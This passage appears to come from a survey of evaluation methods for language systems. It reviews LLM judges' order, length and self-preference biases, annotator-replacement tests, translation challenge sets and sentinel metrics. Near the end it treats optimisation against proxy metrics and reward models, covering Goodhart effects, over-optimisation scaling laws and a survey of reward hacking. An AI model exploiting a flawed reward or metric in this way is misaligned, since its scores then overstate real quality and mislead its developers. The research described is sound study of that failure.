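Order effects had become small in the best judges but not in the cheaper ones, whose verdicts changed most often on the harder benchmark when the order was swapped. Rerunning a judge with the same order does not reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of any judge when given the same pair in the same order several times (an alpha of 0.99), but swapping the order changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

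Norman and colleagues also report a "position bias", the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. For Qwen 3 8B it is 19.2 points. But if 18.9% of verdicts change with the order and there are no ties, the first answer's share can be at most 9.5 points from 50%. Ties or a different sample must have contributed to the larger figure, so the rate of changed verdicts is safer to use.

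The standard correction is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the cost and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties, which prevents false wins but doesn't show which answer is better. Assigning the order at random requires no extra calls and balances the effect over many comparisons, though single verdicts remain unreliable. Zheng and colleagues also put three examples of good judgements in the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, and they caution that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

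Scoring each answer separately avoids the order problem. GPT-4's separate scores agreed with people as often as its comparisons did when ties were left out (85%). They agreed less often when ties were included (60% versus 66%), because separate scoring produces more ties.

### Length

A clean way to test whether a judge prefers long answers is to add length without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list before the original, so that each item appeared twice in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. GPT-4 also wrote the padding, so its result may partly reflect how it treats its own text.

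Norman and colleagues conclude that the problem has mostly disappeared under a standard comparison prompt. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If the better chatbots in MT-Bench also wrote longer answers, a good judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length, and correlations this close to zero for every judge would be surprising. Norman and colleagues didn't repeat the padding test, and they warn against applying their result to other prompts.

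Length control is a statistical correction for this bias. It estimates how strongly the judge's preference depends on the difference in length, then predicts what the preference would be if the answers were equally long. The best-known example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge. According to Oliva and colleagues, its developers validated it by the rank correlation between its system scores and those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on visitors' votes. Those visitors may also prefer long answers, so agreement with their votes does not prove that the bias is gone. Nor does ranking systems well show that the correction is right for any single comparison. If one answer is longer because it covers a point that the other omits, adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

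### A model's own answers

An LLM judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a model that often picks its own answers may write better ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared each chatbot's share of wins under an LLM judge with its share under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges favoured some other models too. Because the study covered few models and the differences were small, the researchers could not determine whether the bias was real. A proper experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

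Later studies found clearer evidence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises them as showing that judges recognise and favour their own text, and that this preference is linked to how familiar the text is to the judge, as well as to the model family that produced it. If so, choosing a judge from a different company may not remove the bias, since text from one model can be familiar to another trained on similar data.

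Bavaresco and colleagues found that every judge agreed more closely with human raters on human-written text than on machine-written text, which they interpreted as bias towards machine output. But their datasets of human and machine text cover different tasks, so the machine text may just have been harder to rate.

Some researchers combine several judges so that their individual preferences partly cancel out. The evidence on such juries is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human raters better than one large model did. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a jury of six judges did only as well as the best single judge.

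### Testing a judge against each rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison between judges and people into a formal test of whether a judge can stand in for a human rater:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the absent rater.
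2. Count how often the judge matched the others at least as well as the absent rater did, and how often the reverse was true. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of the judge.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

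Suppose three raters call an answer rude, a fourth calls it polite, and the judge calls it rude. When the fourth rater is set aside, the judge matches all three remaining raters and the fourth matches none, so the judge does better. When the first rater is set aside, the judge and the first rater each match two of the remaining three, so they tie.

Suppose that over 100 items the judge does better than one rater on 15, does worse on 20 and ties on 65. The rates are 0.80 for the judge and 0.85 for the rater. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.059, or about −2.5, and the judge wins even though the rater matched the other raters slightly better. With a margin of 0.1, the statistic is about −0.8 and the judge does not win. The margin can therefore decide the result, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers,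 so the test is most lenient when the judge would replace experts.

They tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, the set of rated news summaries, but most passed on restaurant reviews. Adding four examples to the prompt brought two models above the threshold on SummEval, probably because the examples showed them how people used the scale. The failure on MT-Bench does not overturn the 2023 result, because the version they used had only about two ratings per item. Setting one aside usually left a single person's rating to compare with, and a good judge can fail such a small test.

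The test needs the same raters to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) removes this requirement. The method draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this with many samples, and the judge passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of them. On SummEval, the human alpha was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and alpha with the judge included must stay above about 0.56. That alpha averaged 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

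The 18 judges, tested on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). This rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, but the 47% is somewhat optimistic because Omar and colleagues chose the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results. Every judge passed on the restaurant review dataset, but none passed on persuasion, hate speech, image captions or loneliness. For loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, while the best panel that included a judge reached only 0.61.

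One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the 9 combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the alpha for human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when this alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below 0.2.

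### When more than one rating is defensible

Both tests favour judges that side with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on their measure for comparing judges. Favouring the majority makes sense if minority ratings are mistakes, but raters may also disagree because an item has more than one acceptable rating, which Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy.

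Forcing raters to choose one label hides cases where more than one label is reasonable. Suppose ten people all think a remark could fairly be called either rude or blunt, but seven pick "rude" when they have to choose. A judge that labels the remark "blunt" counts as wrong because it disagrees with the majority, although all ten people would have accepted its answer. Asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable would show that they accept both.

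Nakamura and colleagues offer evidence that much disagreement between judges and people is of this kind. They took 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text uses moral rhetoric, and themselves labelled 100 texts for each task without discussing them. Thirteen language models followed the same written instructions. In the seven tasks where the three human labellers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the human labellers' alpha was 0.28 and the models' was 0.29 to 0.44.

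The models and the people also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of tasks, models agreed with one person 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when they did not. After the researchers rewrote the rules for one task to make them clearer, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models improved to nearly that level. Two of the smallest models got worse, perhaps because the new rules were longer and more complicated.

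The study may make the models look better than they are. The human raters were untrained in these tasks, and the researchers drafted the instructions with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. However, they got similar results on three tasks with the original, more detailed instructions. Disagreement on the same texts is also compatible with shared mistakes, since the same wording may mislead both people and models.

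Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 20 of 100 texts could fairly go either way and 30 of the other 80 are positive, the share of positive texts is between 30% and 50%. The range reflects the ambiguity, but it will often be too wide to distinguish two similar systems.

### Graders of harmful answers

Safety tests often use a language model to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and published checks of these judges disagree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by chatbots, six people each checked 30 responses for a particular violation. The model agreed with them on 86.7% of 180 labels, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of 90 labels, with a kappa of 0.76. The model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, but the samples are so small that the true gap could be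 several points wider or nonexistent.

The results were much worse on DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Bavaresco and colleagues report a kappa of −0.24 for GPT-4o on its larger set, compared with 0.27 between one person and the pooled human ratings. Judges refused to rate many items, and these refusals were replaced with random labels. That should pull kappa towards zero, not below it, so refusals cannot fully explain the result. The problem remains with newer models. When Omar and colleagues replaced one human rating with a judge's on a smaller DICES set, agreement fell for 10 of 11 judges, from an initial alpha of only 0.20.

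*EUDAIMONIA* asked whether a response broke one specific rule, and people mostly agreed on the answer. Raters of the DICES conversations agreed much less about what was safe, so a judge had less of a shared standard to match.

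## Controlled tests of metrics

Comparing a metric with human ratings shows how often the metric is wrong but seldom why, because real outputs differ in many ways at once. A controlled test changes one thing and records the effect on the score. The researcher knows in advance what the effect should be, so the test needs few or no human ratings.

Suppose a translation correctly says that a clinic opens at nine. Changing "nine" to "five" introduces an error, so a valid metric should lower the score. Changing "opens at nine" to "is open from nine" keeps the meaning, so the score should barely change. A metric has to pass both tests, since each is easy to pass alone. One that deducts a point for every changed word passes the first, and one that gives every text the same score passes the second. The error should also lower the score more than the rewording does. A metric that falls by 0.02 for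 the wrong time and by 0.05 for the rewording would rank the false translation above the true one.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of test cases designed to test a suspected weakness. WMT, the translation conference, collects these sets from outside research teams, runs the metrics on them, and returns the scores to the teams for analysis. Lavie and colleagues describe four sets from 2025.

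CoDrift contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. A language model wrote the 3,326 items, which vary by design in how long the irrelevant part is and how close it stays to the topic. Reference-free metrics, including COMETKiwi and versions of MetricX, often gave these translations high scores. The error is fairly realistic, because language models sometimes add unrequested text when they translate.

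GAMBIT+ tests whether metrics for machine translation favour one gender. Its source texts mention an occupation without giving the person's gender, and each has two translations, one masculine and one feminine, that are otherwise identical and should score the same. All ten metrics analysed showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions. With 289,443 pairs of translations, however, even a negligible difference would be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. The average normalised gap was under 4% for several variants of COMET, over 70% for rankedCOMET and over 100% for UvA-MT. RankedCOMET converts the scores of COMET-22 into ranks, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one when many translations have similar scores. Most metrics favoured the masculine version overall, but often favoured the feminine one for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

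MSLC25, which has only 369 items, includes empty translations and translations in the wrong language, and some metrics gave these unexpected scores. The fourth set, SSA-MTE, tests how well metrics agree with human ratings on 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa the correlation was about 0.1. The overlap metric chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the best trained metric submitted.

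A challenge set can show that a metric has a weakness, but not that the weakness affects how the metric ranks systems. If one real translation in a thousand drifts off topic, a metric that misses every case could still rank systems well. But it would be dangerous for a company that publishes every translation scoring above a threshold.

### Damage made to order

Writing a challenge set by hand takes time, and most of the existing ones are for translation. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, have a language model produce the errors instead, and then ask whether the result could replace human ratings when researchers compare metrics. Their method has four steps:

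1. Give the model a reference text and ask for a version with a set level of damage, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (severe invention).
2. Score every damaged text with each metric, and compute the Spearman correlation between the scores and the damage levels, with the sign reversed so that a good metric gets a positive figure.
3. Compute the same metrics' correlations with human ratings on an ordinary dataset.
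4. Correlate the two lists across metrics. Eigler and colleagues call the result the meta-correlation.

If chrF ranks above METEOR and METEOR above BLEU on both the synthetic data and the human ratings, the meta-correlation is 1. The meta-correlation compares only the order of the metrics. A metric that has a correlation of 0.8 with the damage levels might have a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings, so the best metric's score on synthetic data does not measure how well it agrees with human ratings.

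The study used three open models, each with and without examples of damage in the prompt, which makes six set-ups. The table gives the lowest and highest meta-correlation among them:

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, Czech | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| Answers to questions, Slovak | 0.774 | 0.955 |
| Answers to questions, Ukrainian | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Answers to questions, English (MOCHA) | 0.211 | 0.872 |
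| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.276 | 0.491 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.269 | 0.513 |

For news summaries, the meta-correlation was 0.833 in one set-up and 0.043 in another. The method works well for some tasks, but a researcher with a new task would not know whether it is one of them, or which model to use. Qwen 3 without examples gave the best result for Czech answers and one of the worst for English to Czech translation. The wording of the prompt mattered less. Across five versions of the instructions for the Czech answers, the meta-correlation had a standard deviation of less than 0.06.

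The figure for Czech to Ukrainian is high partly because ROUGE's standard program discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore fails on Ukrainian under both methods, and both rank it low, which raises the agreement between them. Outlying systems inflate agreement between metrics and people in much the same way. The other rows may have a similar problem, because the study had only seven metrics and obtained more data points by running each with several settings. BLEU falls in both rankings as it counts longer word sequences, but this agreement is little evidence of whether BLEU is better than BERTScore.

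Eigler and colleagues attribute the low figures for English to Czech to the difficulty of ranking systems that are all good. They expect languages with more varied output, such as Icelandic, to be easier. But the Icelandic figures are no higher than the Czech ones, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

A more basic problem is that inserted errors may not resemble real ones. The model produces each text by damaging the reference, so the text keeps less of the reference's wording as the damage increases. A real system writes its answer independently and may be right in entirely different words. Overlap metrics could therefore look better on the synthetic data than on real output. Each text's damage level is also only the level the prompt requested, which may differ from the actual damage. Eigler and colleagues warn that a model with a poor command of Hausa or Zulu may not damage text consistently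 in that language, and they advise collecting a few human ratings before relying on the method for a new language or task.

### Metrics deprived of information

WMT uses sentinel metrics as a check. These are models deliberately denied part of a metric's usual input, and researchers test whether their agreement with human judgments falls as far as it should.

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) introduced three metrics, one that receives only the source, one only the reference, and one only the translation. Each starts from XLM-RoBERTa, the language model that COMET-22 also builds on, and is trained on human ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2022. A model that never receives the translation can't learn what makes a translation good, but it can learn what tends to accompany low ratings. For example, if sentences with many names are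 harder to translate, a model that gives all such sentences low scores will correlate with human ratings across a whole test set, even though names don't make a translation bad. It can't use names to rank translations of the same passage, because they all contain the same ones.

On Chinese to English translations from 2023, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth when Perrella and colleagues pooled all the passages and joint last when they compared only translations of the same passage. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 and has no training on translation ratings, rose from seventh to joint first. The researchers suspect that trained metrics use the same shortcuts as the sentinels, as well as real signs of quality. If so, pooling gave trained metrics credit for those shortcuts.

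At WMT 2025, the sentinels' scores mostly supported the test. The source-only sentinel, which can't tell systems apart, had a system-level soft pairwise accuracy of 0.509, the floor for an uninformative metric. The sentinel that receives only the translation scored 0.572, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.849. Fluency was therefore not enough to identify the better systems, and a metric had to compare the translation with another text.

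Seven real metrics and judges, including COMETKiwi, scored below 0.572, although they had the source as well as the translation. On the two language pairs without references, the translation-only sentinel (0.593) also scored higher than MetricX-25 (0.583). If the test is sound, results like these are evidence against the metrics. But a low sentinel score rules out only the shortcuts that the sentinel could have used, and a test may have others.

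### Catastrophic translations

Some systems at WMT 2025 produced text in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. This gave Lavie and colleagues a set of extreme failures that nobody had to insert. They called a translation catastrophic if the first human rater gave it less than 10 points out of 100. For each metric, they then found the threshold that best separated these translations from the rest. The table gives the resulting F1 in percent for translations from English:

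| Rater | Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 23 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 | 49 | 16 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 44 | 12 |
| BLEU | 80 | 39 | 18 | 14 | 35 | 9 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

In the first three languages, where the main problem was the wrong dialect or script, the second human was clearly better than any metric. The gap is probably wider in practice, because each metric's threshold was the best one for these translations, and a user would have to choose it in advance.

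Scores are not comparable across columns because F1 depends on how common the failures are. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, flagging all of them gives a recall of 1, a precision of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). For Arabic, many metrics scored exactly 76%, including the sentinel that never receives the translation. Flagging everything would produce this score if about 61% of the translations were catastrophic. Claude 4's 77% for Arabic therefore shows almost no ability to detect catastrophic translations, while its 73% for Serbian shows real ability.

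For Russian, the second human rater did no better than the source-only sentinel. The two raters evidently disagreed about which translations deserved fewer than 10 points, so metrics had little to detect. For Icelandic, GPT-4.1 did better than the second rater, but since human agreement was 46%, this shows only that GPT-4.1 matched the first rater's judgement more often.

It is unclear why BLEU's figure for Serbian is as high as 18%, since a translation in Latin letters shares almost no words with a Cyrillic reference and should score close to zero. Developers don't need a quality metric to detect the wrong alphabet, which a few lines of code can check. Dialect is harder to check because two varieties can share a script, as Egyptian and standard Arabic do.

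### Poor references

Metrics that compare a translation with a reference should suffer when the reference is bad. Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect by treating the references as if they came from one more competing system. In five language pairs, human raters placed the reference alone at the top. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), it finished around the middle of the table. The next table shows how each metric's average system-level agreement with people differed between the two groups:

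| Rater | Change with poor references | Uses the reference |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.163 | Yes |
| chrF | −0.152 | Yes |
| BLEU | −0.151 | Yes |
| BERTScore | −0.148 | Yes |
| COMET-22 | −0.043 | Yes, with the source |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.030 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.199 | No |
| Command R7B | +0.201 | No |

Agreement with people fell by roughly 0.14 to 0.16 for overlap and word-similarity metrics, as expected, but the comparison isn't a controlled test because the two groups contain different languages. Llama and Command R7B, in the last two rows, never received the references, so reference quality can't have affected them. Their agreement with people still rose by 0.2, more than any other metric's fell. Small language models may handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. A similar difference between languages could also account for part of the fall in BLEU, or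 hide part of it.

To isolate the effect, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, kept the translation fixed and swapped the other inputs. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and scored each of them three times: with its own source and reference, with the source replaced by an unrelated sentence, and with the reference replaced by an unrelated one. These are the average scores:

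| Metric | Matching inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

Giving COMET the wrong source lowered its score by only 0.04, even though the text was no longer a translation of that source. The score fell by 0.44 with the wrong reference, although the text was still a correct translation. The reference had the larger effect in 99.5% of cases. The other two metrics responded much more to the source than COMET did. For MetricX, the source and reference had about equal effects in translations from English, but the reference mattered more in translations into English.

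Gain and colleagues conclude that metrics should treat the source as the authority and the reference as supporting evidence. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a translation is faithful or unfaithful to its source, and a reference records only one translator's choices. *ACES* (2023), the test collection that supplied their examples, had already pointed to the problem of ambiguous references. If a German sentence says that someone sat by the river and the reference reads "he sat by the bank", only the source shows that "he sat by the savings bank" is wrong, but metrics that use references tended to ignore the source.

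This doesn't mean that COMET ranks systems badly. In ordinary data the source and the reference mean the same thing, so a metric loses little by relying on the reference, which is easier to compare with the translation because both are in the same language. COMETKiwi, which compares the translation only with the source, did far worse than COMET-22 at WMT 2025. An unrelated sentence is also a much worse reference than a clumsy translation. If a poor reference lowers every system's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. A metric is most likely to misrank systems when the reference contains an error that some systems repeat and others avoid.

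### Systems tuned to the metric

All the tests so far assume that systems are not optimised for the metric that scores them, but developers often do this. They may have a system generate many candidate translations and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the metric as the reward in training. Goodhart's law predicts that this will cause problems: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

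Random error alone can cause some of the overstatement that comes from selecting systems by a metric. If a metric's score is the true quality plus independent noise, the candidate with the highest score will usually be one whose noise was positive. When quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is the gain in score multiplied by the metric's reliability. If the reliability is 0.8, selecting candidates that score 10 points above average yields a real gain of 8 points on average. The tuned system has improved, but its score overstates the improvement by a quarter, while the score of a rival that did not select by the metric is not inflated in this way.

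In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined trained metrics with LLM judges to produce a provisional ranking, and warned that some systems had been optimised for those metrics. They had included the judges partly to reduce bias towards such systems, but some participants had used one of the judging methods as a reward in training. For English to Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. Either tuning to the metrics or the trained metrics' difficulty with dialects could explain this disagreement.

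When Lavie and colleagues left out the likely tuned systems, COMET-22 drew level with BLEU, but not every metric gained. The systems that remained were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services:

| Metric | All systems | Without likely tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
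| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Agreement rose for the metrics that developers are most likely to optimise and stayed almost the same for chrF and BLEU, which few still use as targets. If the remaining systems had merely been easier to rank, agreement should have risen for chrF too.

The comparison is still observational, since nobody trained the same system with and without COMET as its target. The organisers judged which systems were likely to have been tuned, and the excluded ones differ in other ways, such as being built specifically for translation. The translation-only sentinel has the largest gain in the table, 0.112, although developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems for it. The sentinel has the same base model and kind of training data as COMET, so text optimised for COMET may also score well on it. Alternatively, general-purpose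 models may differ more visibly in fluency, which would help any metric that uses only the translation. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any part in its training, and this advice holds under either explanation.

### The curve of over-optimisation

Researchers have run controlled experiments on reward models, which are learned metrics that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how true quality changes as optimisation against a reward model increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and defined the "gold" score. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to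 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed a simple curve:

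gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors begin to lower it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would be 0 for a single answer, 0.83 for the best of 10, and 1.00 for the best of about 150. It would fall to 0.66 for the best of 60,000, while the proxy score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

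If the proxy's only fault were independent noise of the kind described above, more selection would bring smaller gains than the proxy indicated, but never a loss. The fall therefore means that the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers, and that strong optimisation finds those answers. An agreement study on ordinary answers would contain few of them and could miss the fault.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall (with β × log d in place of β × d). It needed a larger divergence to reach the peak, so divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise it and had much the same effect as stopping early.

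Later work extended the result to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines over-optimisation in these methods, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they deteriorate in a similar way as the divergence grows. The problem persists without an explicit metric because the preference data are still a limited sample of what people want.

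How much the amount of preference data matters was the question that Gao and colleagues could not answer with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain from a simplified model, in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of quality between answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help, and only more comparisons can. With p = 1, the logarithmic term caps the gain at 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the cap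 by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with realistic noise. Fits to M or √M were far worse. A fit to log M was almost as good, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the results show that returns diminish steeply but are not enough to determine the exact formula.

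The researchers found each peak using the gold score, which a developer working with real people doesn't have. The developer sees only the proxy's score, which doesn't show when the peak has passed, and has to collect new human ratings along the way to detect it. In both experiments the gold standard was a reward model, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. People may disagree with a learned metric in ways that a second, larger model does not, so the curve for human preferences could turn down sooner.

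## Scores compared with results in use

Human ratings record what people think of an output, not what happens when someone uses it. A rater may give high marks to a translated timetable that makes a traveller miss a train. To find out whether a metric predicts results in use, researchers have to use several systems for their intended task, measure how well the task gets done, and check whether the systems with higher scores did better.

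Few studies have compared metric scores with results in use. Among the 34 papers in his review of BLEU, Reiter found only one that compared the scores of whole systems with people's performance on a task, and its correlations were all low or negative. None of the 34 evaluated systems in real use. The people who judged the output were usually paid subjects, crowd workers or the researchers themselves. Eight years later, in *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) still found very little research on how language systems affect real-world results.

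### Texts that people and programs have to use

The one exception in the review was a study by Belz and Gatt, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (2008). They tested 15 programs that describe one item, such as a piece of furniture, so that a reader can pick it out from others. Thirty people read the descriptions, called up the pictures when they were ready, and clicked on the item they thought was meant. Belz and Gatt also scored each program with BLEU, using human-written descriptions as references.

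| Outcome | Correlation with BLEU |
|---|---|
| Time to read the description | 0.39 |
| Time to find the item | 0.04 |
| Share of wrong clicks | −0.08 |

Lower is better for all three outcomes, so a valid metric should have strong negative correlations with them. Instead, people tended to read the descriptions from high-scoring programs more slowly. The program with the highest BLEU score (0.52) had the longest search time, at 2.19 seconds, and the program with the lowest score (0.17) had a search time of 2.18 seconds.

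With 15 programs, each of these correlations could be off by about 0.5 by chance, so the study doesn't prove that BLEU is unrelated to performance. But a correlation of −0.70 or stronger, which Reiter would count as at least medium, is unlikely for any of the three outcomes. The error rates are the weakest evidence, because they did not differ significantly between programs and so left little for a metric to predict. The task was also unusual for BLEU, because the programs only chose which properties to mention and a simple converter turned them into words.

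Translation is closer to BLEU's intended use. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, studied translations that another program has to act on. In their example, someone asks in Chinese for Jamaican food in Cambridge, but the system translates this as a question about a meal in Jamaica, so a search program would look for restaurants in the wrong country.

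The researchers started with inputs that a program handled correctly in English. They machine-translated versions of the same inputs from other languages into English, ran the program on the translations, and recorded a breakdown whenever it failed. They scored the translations with nine metrics and labeled a translation as bad if its score fell below a threshold, which they chose for each metric using separate data. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient between these labels and the breakdowns for four of the metrics. UniTE is a learned metric, and COMET-DA is an early version of COMET.

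| Metric | Turning questions into database queries | Finding answers in a text | Tracking what a user wants in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| COMET-DA | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| UniTE | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |

Moghe and colleagues call any coefficient below 0.3 negligible, and no metric reached 0.3 on any task. If half of the translations caused a breakdown, and false positives and false negatives were equally common, a coefficient of 0.262 would mean that 63% of the metric's predictions were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

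These results concern single translations, so the same metrics might still be useful for ranking whole systems. The results also depend on the programs that process the translations. The researchers attribute every breakdown to a translation error, but a program may also fail on a correct translation with unfamiliar wording, and a measure of translation quality shouldn't be expected to predict that. The study is therefore good evidence that these metrics are poor at detecting failures in a pipeline of programs, but weaker evidence that they are poor measures of translation quality.

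Professional translators sometimes correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had more than 30 professional translators correct machine translations from English to Czech. The translators made fewer changes when the system was better, but BLEU did not reliably predict how long the work took or how good the final text was. An agency that chose a system by its BLEU score might therefore reduce its translators' typing without saving them time. An earlier experiment with an older type of translation system found a clearer relationship between BLEU and time, possibly because the researchers had artificially lowered the quality of some output and so had a wider range of quality to compare.

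### Code that passes its tests

Tests of computer programs seem less open to this criticism, since they run the code. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problem reports from 12 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that a model receives a report and the project's code as it was before the problem was fixed, and writes a patch. A grading program then checks that the tests that failed before the original human fix now pass, and that those that passed before it still pass.

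Suppose a model has to fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. One set of tests would check that the program no longer crashes on that date, and a second set would check that it still handles other dates. The model doesn't see these tests, so it can't write code just to satisfy them. But they don't check whether the patch is readable, documented or consistent with the rest of the project, which also matters to the maintainers who decide whether to merge it.

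METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, compared test results with staff reviews on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

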